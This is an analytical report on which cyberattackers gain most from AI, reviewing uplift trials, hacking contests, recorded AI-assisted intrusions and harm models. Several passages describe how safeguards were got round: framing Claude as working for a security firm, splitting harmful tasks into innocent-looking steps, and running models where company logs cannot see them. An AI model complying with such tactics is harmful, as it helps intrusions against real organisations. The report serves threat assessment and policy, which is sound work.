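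Governments may soon have to connect the two kinds of evidence. In August 2026, security ministers from the Five Eyes countries discussed which characteristics of an AI model might require more government scrutiny, but they did not publish a list (Five Country Ministerial, 2026). For such a list to reflect NCSC's concern about states, officials would have to turn a forecast such as "routine use by 2028" into something testers could check before a model's release, such as how many unpatched systems the model can break into per day of an expert's time.

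## Who gains most from AI in controlled tests

The most direct test of who gains from AI is to give people of different skill levels the same hacking tasks, let a random half use AI, and compare the results. RAND ran such a trial for AISI. Novices appeared to gain more than technically trained people, but most of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Four weeks after publishing these results, RAND reported that newer AI agents could complete the same tasks with almost no human help. The main evidence that skilled people gain more comes from a hacking contest and concerns speed.

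### RAND's randomised trial

Aguirre and colleagues divided their 157 participants equally between a group that could use AI tools and a control group that worked without AI. They also compared novices with "technical" participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. The trial was about lower-skilled attackers, so neither skill group represents professional hackers.

The tasks covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. They included three complete attack chains, which participants worked through as a series of questions. Participants had eight hours for the harder challenges. The AI models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants used them as chatbots, so the AI gave advice and wrote code, but the person had to carry out each step.

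| Gain from AI | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the easiest attack chain | 18 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Speed, among people who completed a challenge | 2.2 times faster | 1.4 times faster |

Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. Most of the estimated gains were not statistically significant, so chance alone could explain them.

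AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and think AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue. A volunteer may give up on a frustrating exercise, but someone who wants to rob a company already has a reason to keep going. If AI mainly kept volunteers motivated, the trial overstates its value to a determined criminal, though any basic skills it taught should help a criminal too.

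The speed figures are also weak because the people who finished were not a random sample of either group, even though random assignment had made the two groups similar at the start. If AI enabled slow novices to finish when they would otherwise have failed, they would have raised the AI group's average time, and the true gain in speed would be larger than 2.2 times.

### What a trial of this size can detect

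The gain of 18 percentage points could be due to chance, because the trial had only 157 participants. Suppose that half of them were novices, about 39 with AI and 39 without, and that AI raised the novices' completion rate from 30% to 48%. (The group sizes and completion rates are assumed; the 18-point gain is from the trial.) The margin of error would be about 21 points either way, so the true effect could be anything from a slight loss to a gain of almost 40 points. An 80% chance of detecting an 18-point gain would require about 110 novices in each group.

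Showing that novices gained more than technical participants is much harder, because the estimate for each tier has its own error. Under similar assumptions, the 13-point difference between the tiers has a margin of error of about 30 points. Detecting it reliably would take about 1,700 people, more than most researchers can afford to recruit. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 uplift studies from several fields with their interviewees. Those studies had a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000.

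A trial this small could also miss a success rate that matters. If none of 78 people with AI completed a hard attack chain, the true success rate could still be as high as 4%, which would mean many successful attacks if enough novices tried.

A biology trial of similar size also had too few successes to detect anything but a very large effect on completion. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports on 153 novices who attempted laboratory tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. About four people with AI completed the whole workflow (5.2%), compared with about five who had only the internet (6.6%).

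Researchers can get more information from the same number of people by counting partial progress. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues recorded how many steps were completed in 101 attempts by 38 novices at eight simple attack tasks. Participants with AI-written code got 0.88 steps further on average than those with only the internet, a statistically significant difference with a plausible range of 0.16 to 1.71 steps. A second analysis, which compared the groups task by task, also favored the group with AI-written code, but the difference was not significant.

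Che and colleagues also found that weaker participants gained most. Among people who completed tasks both with and without the code, those below the 60th percentile closed 47% of the gap to the best performers. Some of this may be chance, because people who do unusually badly on one attempt tend to do better on the next. But the result is consistent with RAND's tentative finding that AI narrows differences in skill. Neither study included anyone comparable to a professional criminal, so both describe differences near the low end of attacker skill.

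The results of such trials also go out of date quickly. RAND finished its trial in January 2026 and published it on 28 May, when the models it had tested were already old. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed transcripts from the biology trial and found that the mid-2025 models had often given participants wrong advice. Models from 2026 were more often right. The absence of uplift was therefore partly due to the 2025 models, and a developer could not safely assume that it would hold for the next release.

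Paskov and colleagues identify other problems that more participants would not solve. A company may update its model during the trial, so early and late participants use different versions. People in the control group may be used to working with AI, which makes it hard to define "without AI". Most studies recruit whoever is easy to reach, through partner organisations or social media. A student who volunteers for a cybersecurity exercise may differ from a would-be criminal in skill, persistence and willingness to break rules.

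### How refusals affected the results

In RAND's trial, half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer them. Of these, 40% (about 16 of the roughly 78 people with AI) needed three or more follow-up messages, which slowed them down. RAND therefore measured the uplift from models with their safeguards on, as an ordinary customer would use them. An attacker with a stolen or unrestricted model might gain more.

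Refusals may also have reduced novices' gains more than other people's. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) studied players' conversations with an AI assistant in a student hacking contest and found that 91% of the problems with safeguards occurred in the conversations of people with little experience using AI. One player simply asked for a target's social security number. More experienced users gave the assistant more technical detail and seldom met a refusal.

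Other evidence suggests that refusals are a weak barrier. Che and colleagues found that ten models from four families rarely refused a harmful task when it was presented as a series of innocent-looking steps, even though the same models identified the danger when asked about it separately. Open models weaken the barrier further. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open model, matched Claude Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks about four months after Anthropic released Opus. These were individual tasks, so the delay could be longer for complete attacks.

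### When an agent does the work

Sperisen and colleagues returned to the challenges from RAND's trial, running Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in the coding agent Claude Code. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The researchers used plain prompts that contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and intervened only to get round programs that had stopped responding.

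RAND's follow-up tested agents and did not recruit novices. Because their prompts required no expertise, the researchers inferred that a novice could get the same results. This inference is reasonable, although a real novice might not notice that a program had frozen, and Sperisen and colleagues accept that some people would find Claude Code daunting to install. At least one attempt did not start from scratch, because the model used progress that a different model had left on the target system. Real attackers could exploit badly repaired systems in the same way.

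RAND's first trial sorted people by skill because skill was expected to determine how far they got. In the follow-up, training would have made almost no difference, because lack of skill no longer stops people who count as novices by training from completing these tasks. Lack of interest, fear of arrest, or not knowing how to make money from a break-in is more likely to stop them from attacking, and RAND's challenges didn't measure any of these.

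The follow-up also cannot show who gains most from agents. Suppose, hypothetically, that 5% of novices and 40% of technical participants would complete a challenge without AI, and that an agent can complete it for anyone who asks. Novices would gain 95 percentage points and technical participants 60. The less skilled group will always gain more on a task that the agent can do alone, because everyone ends up with the same result. If nobody can complete a task even with AI, neither group gains anything. Researchers can learn whether expertise still matters only from tasks between these extremes, and there are fewer such tasks with each new model.

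### What undefended test systems leave out

RAND's challenges were capture-the-flag exercises, in which players break into practice systems to recover a hidden piece of text, the flag. Nobody defends these systems, so an agent can make hundreds of clumsy attempts without setting off an alarm or losing its access. On a company's network, the same behaviour might alert a security team. Sperisen and colleagues therefore recommend tests with active defenders, but warn that these are expensive and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. They also point out that defenders have AI too, and that tests of attack alone don't account for how it helps them.

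Active defence could make AI attacks much less successful. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the American defence contractor Booz Allen, concludes that a leading model can carry out a complete attack on a real network by itself. But ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Finds AI Model Can Run Full Intrusion Unaided* says that countermeasures designed for AI attackers cut their success by more than 95% in the company's tests. Booz Allen sells defensive products, so it has an interest in both findings.

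An attacker's skill might matter more when someone is defending the system. An experienced hacker can judge which actions will attract attention and can stop an AI agent before it takes them, while a novice may not know that the agent has done anything risky. If so, tests on undefended systems overstate how dangerous novices are relative to experts. No published trial has compared novices and experts using the same agent against a live defender.

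AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a more realistic target, a simulated company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models in the title took over the network without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). That is well within the $1,000 and several days that RAND allows for an operation at OC1, its lowest level.

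An amateur with a subscription could not simply repeat this, because AISI had turned off the models' safeguards. The network's computers had automated protection, but no people or AI responded to the attack. One standard Windows protection was off, and a mistake in the network's set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI thinks a human steering the model could improve the results, but it did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. The test shows that attacking even a fairly well-protected network may not require an expert, but it does not show how much more an expert could do.

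### Evidence that skilled teams gain more

*Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* is the largest comparison of people with and without AI. Its publisher, Hack The Box, runs hacking contests and sells security training. The study compares 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision with 958 teams that did not. All the teams competed in the same three-day, 36-challenge contest in November 2025. The company compared the groups as a whole and then only their highest-ranked teams.

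| Teams compared | Share of challenges solved, AI teams relative to human teams | Speed on solved challenges, AI teams relative to human teams |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 2.9 times |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times | 4.1 times |

Higher in the ranking, AI teams have a smaller advantage over human teams in how many challenges they solve and a larger one in how fast they solve them. This fits the idea that AI lets less skilled people do things they couldn't do before and lets experts get more done in the same time. The weakest AI teams solved more challenges than comparable human teams but, according to a press release from Hack The Box, were 12.5% slower, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops.

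The press release also says that AI enabled "up to 4.1x more output for elite teams". In the company's report, the 4.1 figure measures speed, based on the median time to solve a challenge. Output cannot have risen by that much in the contest, because the best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32. Working four times as fast would increase output fourfold only for an attacker with enough suitable targets and no other bottleneck.

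The choice of measure affects Hack The Box's other results too. AI teams solved 42.6% of the very easy challenges and human teams solved 19.1%. On the easy challenges, the figures were 20.1% and 5.9%. The AI teams' lead therefore shrank from 23.5 to 14.2 percentage points, but the ratio of their solve rate to the human teams' grew from about 2.2 to 3.4. Hack The Box reports ratios, which is partly why it concludes that AI's advantage grows with difficulty until the hardest challenges, where it falls.

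A more serious problem is that teams chose whether to use AI. Those that prepared an agent may already have been more skilled, better funded or more committed, in which case they would have outperformed the rest even without it. RAND avoided this problem by assigning participants at random. Hack The Box's larger sample, with nearly seven times as many teams as RAND had people, does not remove this bias.

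Hack The Box also defined "elite" by how teams ranked in the contest itself, so an ordinary hacker with an excellent agent could appear among the elite AI teams. The 4.1 figure may therefore show that the best AI systems are fast, not that the best hackers gain most from AI. If the company ranked the two groups separately, the top 5% of AI teams would be only six teams.

In RAND's trial, by contrast, AI sped up novices more than technical participants. Both results could be right, because RAND's participants used chatbots while the contest teams used agents, and RAND tested nobody at the level of a winning contest team. But neither result is strong evidence, because RAND's difference could be chance and Hack The Box's could reflect who chose to use AI. The company also has a commercial reason to emphasise that AI works best for skilled teams, since its report advises employers to spend more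 on training.

### Skill with AI and skill at hacking

Tang and colleagues separated hacking knowledge from experience using AI, two kinds of skill that the other studies mostly combine. They ran a 24-hour university contest with 17 new challenges, and 41 of the 95 contestants joined their study. Participants rated their own hacking knowledge and reported how many security challenges they had solved with AI, then used an assistant based on Claude models, including Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1.

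People experienced in both hacking and AI did best. Among those who knew little about hacking but had plenty of experience with AI, 64% still achieved middling or high scores. Among those with neither kind of experience, 85% solved one challenge or none. Of the three participants who knew a fair amount about hacking but had little experience with AI, two also solved no more than one. That group is too small to support a conclusion, but the overall pattern suggests that anyone setting a threshold for "low-skilled" attackers should specify which skill they mean.

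The logs also show that the stronger players told the assistant what they suspected, such as that a server was delaying its replies on purpose, and passed on results it could not see. Weaker players often pasted in the whole challenge and asked for a solution, then asked again when it failed. Asking repeatedly in this way worked only 13% of the time. One player with no hacking experience did much better by asking the assistant to explain things, and solved several challenges.

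Every participant had access to AI, so the study cannot show who gained most from it. Experienced hackers might have won by the same margin without AI. The study also provides little evidence about professionals, because the expert group had only three people and 34 of the 41 participants were undergraduates.

Tang and colleagues ran fully autonomous agents on the same challenges. The best one would have finished second among the human teams, running for about four hours and costing about $95. It used Sonnet 4.5, which the players also had. The researchers concluded that people often limited the results by writing poor prompts and leaving out important details. A novice may therefore do better by handing the task to a good agent than by directing a chatbot. Humans still did better than the agents at reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), so an expert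 may add more there.

### The missing trials

As of early December 2026, no published trial has compared people working with and without late-2026 models. Evaluators have tested what those models can do alone. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, for example, reports that the model found a zero-day in a widely used database system and wrote a working exploit for it. Such a result cannot show whether a novice could have used the exploit, or how much time it would have saved an expert.

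There are also no published trials on professional criminals or state hackers. The closest study is EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025), which tested 24 novices and 24 self-described experts on reverse engineering, a skill both attackers and defenders use. Each participant solved one challenge with AI and one without. Novices understood the programs about 98% faster with AI, which brought them level with experts. The experts showed no significant gain overall. They recognised familiar algorithms two to three times faster, but spent much of the time they saved on harder parts of the program.

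Experts also lost time to the AI's mistakes. In about 20% of sessions, participants pursued something the AI had made up, such as a nonexistent flaw, and spent up to twice as long on it. EURECOM compares this with a METR trial in which experienced programmers were 19% slower with early-2025 AI tools.

This is the clearest experimental evidence that novices gain more than experts, but it is old. The assistant used GPT-4o by default, according to *Potential and Challenges of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering* (2025), and newer models make fewer of the mistakes that slowed the experts down. The study also tested only one skill. By contrast, University of Edinburgh research on real cybercriminals found that AI coding assistants mostly helped people who were already skilled.

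*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* compared ten security professionals with several AI agents at finding flaws in a live university network of about 8,000 computers. An agent called ARTEMIS found nine valid flaws and did better than nine of the ten professionals. Some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, against $60 for a human tester. A skilled group could use such an agent to search more networks for the same money, which would be throughput uplift. But the study did not test professionals working with the agent, so it does not show how much they would gain from using it.

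Expert trials are expensive. In *Calling for top cyber talent*, Trinity, a research project at Stanford, offers expert hackers $2,000 each for about ten hours' work. At that rate, a trial with as many participants as RAND's would cost $314,000 in fees alone. Trinity plans to study how experts solve complex tasks and where AI still falls short of them, but it has not yet published results.

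## Who has gained most in recorded attacks

The trials don't include professional criminals or government hackers, but both have left evidence of using AI in real attacks. Nobody can observe the same attacker carrying out the same attack without AI, so investigators have to judge how skilled the attacker already was and whether the model provided capability uplift or throughput uplift.

Most of the publicly recorded gains are in how much attackers can do in a given time, and several of these went to people who already had some skill. The clearest cases of attackers gaining new abilities involve criminals who had very little skill. The table sorts the main cases by what the attacker could probably do before using AI.

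| Case | Skill before AI | Evidence of skill | What AI added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware seller, 2025 | Low | The seller's use of Claude | Capability |
| Theft of Mexican government data, early 2026 | Unclear, perhaps low | The group was small, but nobody has identified it | Unclear |
| Criminal's zero-day exploit, May 2026 | Unclear | Google describes the attacker only as a criminal | Possibly capability |
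| Six-hour theft of login details, 2026 | Probably mid-level | One news outlet names a known criminal group | Throughput |
| Attacks on network equipment, 2026 | Experienced | Tools and records on the attacker's exposed server | A little throughput |
| Espionage against about 30 organisations, 2025 | State-level | Anthropic's attribution to China, and the system the group built | Mostly throughput |

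### A state campaign with ordinary tools

Maschmeyer describes the Chinese campaign, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, as the first known case of a state-sponsored group using AI at every stage of an attack. The hackers convinced Claude that it was working for a security company and split the operation into tasks that hid its purpose.

Most of the attacks failed, but some successful ones were serious. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) report in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, an analysis for Anthropic, that the group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

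The group used publicly available tools and built its own system that let Claude run them and decide what to do next. The group seems to have gained speed and scale rather than new capabilities, since a state unit could have run the same tools by hand.

The main reason to class these hackers as state-level is Anthropic's attribution, which outsiders cannot easily check. Some security researchers called Anthropic's report "odd" because it left out the technical details that normally help others recognise an attack, and they raised the possibility that it was made up. The hackers' system is better evidence of skill, since a beginner would have struggled to build it in 2025.

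Anthropic also warned, in a statement quoted by MSSP Alert, that groups with less experience and fewer resources could now potentially carry out large attacks of this kind. The campaign is poor evidence for that, because the people who ran it had apparently built the system themselves. Novices could benefit only once somebody shared a similar system with them, and by 2026 several such systems were in circulation.

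### Criminals who lacked the skill

The best evidence of capability uplift comes from cases that Anthropic reported in August 2025. In one, a criminal sold ransomware to other criminals for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic judged that the seller could not have written or fixed the hardest parts, such as the encryption, without Claude.

The evidence of low skill is fairly good in this case, because Anthropic could see what the seller asked for help with. It is still an inference, because competent programmers also ask models to write code they could have written themselves. A company that sees only the conversation may wrongly conclude that such a user depends on the model.

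Anthropic also described North Koreans who had obtained remote jobs at American technology companies under false identities. They seemed unable to write code or communicate professionally in English without Claude. Because they had government backing but only novice skills, a definition would place them at the top of the scale if it ranked attackers by sponsor and near the bottom if it ranked them by training.

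The theft of Mexican government data is harder to classify. Gambit, a security start-up, reported that a small group had used Claude and ChatGPT to break into parts of the government and take 150 gigabytes of sensitive data. It concluded that AI gives a motivated individual "the operational leverage of a nation-state".

Maschmeyer treats the attackers as political hacktivists with limited skill and resources, but nobody has identified them, and he notes that Gambit published no technical detail about the attackers' tools. The attackers used more than 1,000 prompts to guide the models. Either a novice who kept asking until something worked or a competent hacker directing an assistant might produce such a record. Tang and colleagues saw both kinds of user in their student contest.

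A rough comparison is an attack a month earlier in which, Maschmeyer reports, a collective called Chronus took more than 15 times as much data from the Mexican government by traditional means, without depending on AI. Human hackers could therefore already do what the AI-assisted group did, and on a larger scale. But the members of that group may not have been able to do it without AI. If they weren't, AI gave them a new capability, even though the theft was unremarkable by the standards of more skilled groups.

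Gambit's comparison with a state is much weaker. Chronus achieved more without AI, and nobody would say that this gave it the leverage of a nation-state. The theft of a lot of government data is at least as clear a sign of poor defences as of a powerful thief.

### Small groups with a longer reach

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (September 2026) made a more careful version of the same claim. Its main example was an attacker seeking money who had broken into an organisation's cloud computers. From there, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, the attacker used AI agents to plan, build and run a mass theft of login details in less than six hours. The agents managed the search for weak systems and fixed problems as they arose, and the attacker obtained thousands of login details.

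SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* describes attackers working at a scale more typical of larger and better-resourced groups, such as those with links to states. The headline is more dramatic than this claim, which is about volume. An attacker who collects thousands of passwords in an afternoon has not shown that they could enter a hardened network or stay hidden there for a year.

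According to CyberInsider, Google's researchers similarly said that the case mattered because of the agents' speed and independence, and that the techniques were not new. They had not seen any attacker use AI to carry out the whole process of finding and exploiting zero-days against real targets without human help.

A "lesser-resourced" attacker can also be skilled. SecurityWeek identifies the attacker as TeamPCP, a group that writes its own malware and has tampered with widely used software packages since March 2026. ITPro and CyberInsider do not name the attacker. If SecurityWeek is right, experienced criminals carried out the theft and AI made them much faster. The case would then support CrowdStrike's view that mid-level attackers benefit most, but it would be little evidence about novices.

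The state groups in Google's report used AI less impressively. SecurityWeek describes Chinese and Iranian groups using it to research targets and translate deceptive messages, and a North Korean group using it to help steal cryptocurrency. According to CyberInsider, one Chinese-linked group got no further than trying to build an agent that could study a target and choose its own next step. Most of this is throughput uplift, since these groups were researching and deceiving people long before they had AI.

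AI may have given a criminal a new capability in a case that Google identified in May 2026. The attacker had a zero-day exploit that Google believed was developed with AI, the first such exploit it had found. Digital Watch's *Google warns adversaries are industrialising AI-enabled cyberattacks* describes the attacker as a criminal who planned to use the exploit on a mass scale. Google thinks it may have prevented this by discovering the exploit first. If the criminal could not have produced a zero-day exploit before, AI supplied an ability that developers usually associate with skilled groups. But some criminals can already find or buy zero-days, so the exploit alone does not show that the ability was new.

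### When the traces show the AI's skill

Investigators sometimes learn more from an attacker's own computers than from the victim's. The security company TrendAI examined three servers that attackers had left exposed to the internet, with their tools, target lists and command histories still on them. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) describes three quite different uses of AI:

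| Role of AI | What the attacker did |
|---|---|
| AI ran most of the process | 44 agents divided up the work and tested at least 19 organisations for weaknesses within a short period |
| AI assisted a human | A person led a 24-day campaign, with AI speeding up the planning and the writing of tools |
| AI only wrote tools and scripts | An experienced operator ran at least six campaigns over ten months |

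The operator whom TrendAI called experienced relied on AI least. This could mean experts need less help, but one person is too few to show a pattern. This operator may also have formed their habits before good agents existed.

The most automated server produced a report on every organisation in the same format, whoever was operating it, so a skilled team and a teenager who had installed the same software might leave almost identical records. As agents take over more of the work, investigators will find it harder to tell how much the person behind an attack knew.

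All three operators mostly looked for known weaknesses, such as published flaws and default passwords. TrendAI concluded that AI had given attackers a larger workforce, but "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors".

### More attacks, familiar weaknesses

The NCSC reached much the same conclusion in Britain. Its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (24 November 2026) described "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Organisations in several sectors had reported attackers using "agentic offensive frameworks", software packages that let AI agents carry out an attack. The frameworks' makers designed them for security professionals who test a client's defences.

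*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC said none of the weaknesses were new and the agents' tools offered "no new capability" beyond what a typical attacker could get, but also that the frameworks contributed to "an uplift in capability". These statements are compatible if the first is about methods and the second is about results. The uplift is mainly in throughput because, compared with people working without them, the frameworks are faster, search more thoroughly, learn from failure immediately and cost little to run.

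The NCSC's comparison is with a typical attacker, who already knows how to use ordinary hacking tools. Software that adds nothing for that attacker could still enable a beginner, who lacks this knowledge, to attack for the first time, as the RAND follow-up with agents suggests. The NCSC's statement is therefore good evidence about what AI has added for established attackers but weak evidence about beginners.

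More than one class of attacker also uses the frameworks. The most prominent, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October 2026, and the FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it. Traces of Artex on a network therefore don't show whether the intruder was a novice, a gang or a government.

A rise in AI-assisted attacks also doesn't show how many attacks AI added. Three weeks earlier, British officials had said that exploitation was not yet rising in line with the number of flaws AI was finding. Some attackers may have switched to AI agents for break-ins they would have attempted anyway. If a gang that attacks 50 companies a month by hand switches to AI and still attacks 50, AI-assisted attacks rise from zero to 50 a month while the total stays the same.

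The claim that ordinary criminals now have the reach of a state is therefore partly right. A small group with agents can now try far more targets, and the number of people trying matters most for a company with an old password or an unpatched server. The claim is wrong for targets that require stealth. The NCSC found that the frameworks are noisy and easy to detect, and it thought standard security measures could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. It warned that later frameworks might be quieter.

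### What set Anthropic's riskiest users apart

Individual cases can be unrepresentative, so a larger collection should help. Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They recorded 13,873 observations of what these users did with Claude and sorted them with MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques.

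They then gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding together the threat the user posed, the model's contribution to the harm the user sought, and the actual or possible impact. They added these parts rather than multiplying them, as traditional formulas do, so that a user who had built working malware but had no known victim would still receive a meaningful score.

About two-thirds of the users (560) wanted help developing malware. Only 54, or 6.5%, used Claude for "lateral movement", which means moving from one computer to others inside a victim's network. These 54 had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all users, and no other technique distinguished the highest-risk users nearly as well. High-risk users were also much more likely to use Claude for other work inside a network, such as stealing the passwords stored there.

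Guru and colleagues found that users' technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of their score. The correlation was 0.28, which means skill accounted for roughly 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. They concluded that the people who get the most uplift from AI are not necessarily the most skilled.

The data don't fully support that conclusion, because the score measures risk, not uplift. Suppose an expert needs only a little help from Claude to break into a power company, while a novice learns to write their first working malware but never uses it. The novice has gained more, but the expert could easily score higher because the possible impact is much greater.

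Anthropic also based the scores largely on what people did with Claude, although it drew on other intelligence too. A user may look skilled because Claude has already made them more capable. RAND's levels have the same relabelling problem.

The change over time is more informative about novices. The share of users with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues say that more people with low and moderate skill were using Claude in live operations, whereas earlier users like them had mostly used it to prepare. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. But if the rest is real, less skilled people were starting to do things that only a small group of high-risk users had done before.

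The group behind the Chinese campaign received the maximum risk score of 100. It used 30 techniques, about as many as each of dozens of medium-risk users, but stood out because it connected the techniques into an operation that Claude could mostly run alone. Knowing how to organise agents may now matter more than knowing many hacking techniques, which is another reason for a threshold to specify the kind of skill it covers.

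Researchers at Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research arm, gave much more weight to prior skill. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, describes records of AI use that the team collected from attackers' own machines. Novices built working malicious programs, but the programs did little and the novices could not improve them. Skilled users pushed the models to produce far more sophisticated software.

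Both findings can be true, because Talos judged what people achieved with AI, while Anthropic judged how much risk they posed. Neither finding shows who gained most from AI, because even without it, an expert would have built better software than a novice.

### Who is missing from the records

An AI company can see only the misuse of its own models, and Anthropic's records include only the people it caught misusing Claude. ITPro reports that one Chinese-linked group ran a model on cloud computers it had broken into, which kept its requests out of any AI company's logs. Biasini's team watched another attacker give up on a model that refused to help and switch to one without safeguards, which did the task. The NCSC says attackers also use cheap open models and buy access to commercial ones from illegal resellers.

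Skilled groups are probably harder to catch. Talos relied on records that attackers left behind, and TrendAI relied on servers they left open. Guru and colleagues included only accounts that revealed enough about the user's methods to classify, so a careful spy who asked a few harmless-looking questions might not appear.

Differences in detection rates can distort records of who misuses AI. Suppose, using invented figures, that investigators catch half of the novices who misuse AI but only one in 20 state groups. If they caught 100 novices and 10 state groups, there would really be 200 of each. The records would show ten times as many novices as state groups, even though the two were equally common.

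The bias can also run the other way, because security companies, governments and journalists pay more attention to a suspected foreign spy than to a teenager who hacks a small shop. Novices may therefore be common in a company's list of banned accounts but rare among published cases. Counting either banned accounts or published cases would be a bad way to decide which attackers benefit most.

The organisations that publish these cases often have something to sell. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) both announced new findings about autonomous attacks and promoted Google's AI security product. Gambit also sells security. Anthropic's interests are mixed, because a report of misuse advertises its model's power and the company's ability to catch offenders, but also shows that its safeguards failed.

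Honest mistakes can also exaggerate the danger. The security company ESET initially mistook PromptLock, an AI-powered ransomware program, for an active threat. NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection* explains that it was a prototype university researchers had built to show that such software was possible.

Companies with a commercial motive can still report true findings, but their statements deserve more weight when they make the danger sound smaller. Google said that its six-hour case involved no new technique, and TrendAI said that attackers were still looking for unsecured systems. Both companies would have gained more from announcing a new kind of attack. The NCSC, which has no product to sell, also found old weaknesses and faster attacks. The evidence for throughput uplift is therefore stronger than the evidence for most claims about new capabilities,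 although it comes mainly from attackers who were noisy or careless enough to be noticed.

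## Which attackers could cause a catastrophe

AI can help an attacker a great deal without making a catastrophe much more likely. Most of the recorded gains have gone to attackers who use familiar methods to break into more systems. A catastrophe may require something different, such as a program that spreads out of control or an attack that shuts down a power grid. One way to compare classes of attackers is to estimate how much harm each would cause in a year.

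### Adding up the harm

For each class of attacker, expected harm is the product of four factors:

number of attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The total expected harm is the sum of these products over all classes. The figures below are invented.

| | Novices | Criminal groups | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100,000 | 1,000 | 20 |
| Attacks per attacker per year | 2 | 50 | 10 |
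| Chance of success | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| Successful attacks per year | 2,000 | 5,000 | 100 |
| Average damage per success | $50,000 | $1 million | $20 million |
| Expected harm per year | $100 million | $5 billion | $2 billion |

Criminal groups cause most of the harm here because they attack often and do fairly serious damage each time. They would also account for most of the increase if AI helped all attackers equally. Doubling every class's chance of success would add $5 billion of harm from criminals, $2 billion from states and $100 million from novices.

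Novices would have to cause 50 times as much harm to match the criminals, but their numbers and success rate could both rise a lot. If AI attracted ten times as many novices and raised their chance of success from 1% to 10%, they would cause $10 billion of harm a year. States have less scope for either increase, since there are few governments and their 50% success rate can at most double. They would overtake the criminals if they attacked more often or did enough damage per attack. For example, if their average damage tripled to $60 million, their total would rise to $6 billion.

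Groups that attack most often may also succeed most often, in which case the formula understates the harm because it multiplies averages. Ten times as many attacks also might not cause ten times the damage, because attackers compete for the same victims and companies spend more on security after losing money.

### When only very large events count

If only attacks costing at least $10 billion count, average damage is a poor guide because it doesn't show how often a successful attack reaches that threshold. The probabilities below are also invented.

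| | Novices | Criminal groups | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks per year | 2,000 | 5,000 | 100 |
| Chance that a success costs $10 billion or more | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 2,000 |
| Expected frequency of such events | One in 50,000 years | One in 200 years | One in 20 years |

States cause less than a third of the total harm in this example but about nine-tenths of the catastrophes. Even if novices succeeded 100 times as often, they would cause only one catastrophe every 500 years. But if AI also made each successful novice attack as dangerous as a criminal group's, novices would cause one every five years, more often than states would.

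Which attackers could cause a catastrophe depends heavily on whether AI lets novices carry out a different kind of attack or only more of the simple ones. Trials with a hundred or so volunteers can't measure a one-in-a-million chance, so researchers have to rely on models and expert judgement.

### The risk models of December 2025

Murray and colleagues used the same four factors to model nine attack scenarios, measuring harm as economic loss in dollars. Each scenario combines an attacker from one of RAND's five levels with a target and a method.

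| Attacker | Attack | Estimated harm with AI of October 2025, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Diverting invoice payments through phishing | Higher (the largest rise) |
| OC2 | Using purchased passwords to steal data for extortion | Higher |
| OC2 | Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals | Higher |
| OC3 | Flooding a company's systems with traffic | Higher |
| OC3 | Ransomware against a small or medium-sized company | Higher |
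| OC3 | Ransomware against a large company | Lower |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a regional electricity company | Higher |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a major electricity company | Higher |
| OC5 | Stealing weapons designs | Lower |

The ransomware scenario for smaller companies shows how the method works. Murray and colleagues started with about 700 groups and individuals who rent ransomware from its makers. They narrowed these down to ten gangs, of about ten people each, that use this particular method against companies of this size. They assumed that each gang makes 200 attempts a year. An attempt has to get through nine uncertain steps, with chances of success between 50% and 90%, so only 6.4% of attempts succeed. Each success costs the victim about $0.8 million in ransom and recovery. Without AI, the expected harm is therefore:

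10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

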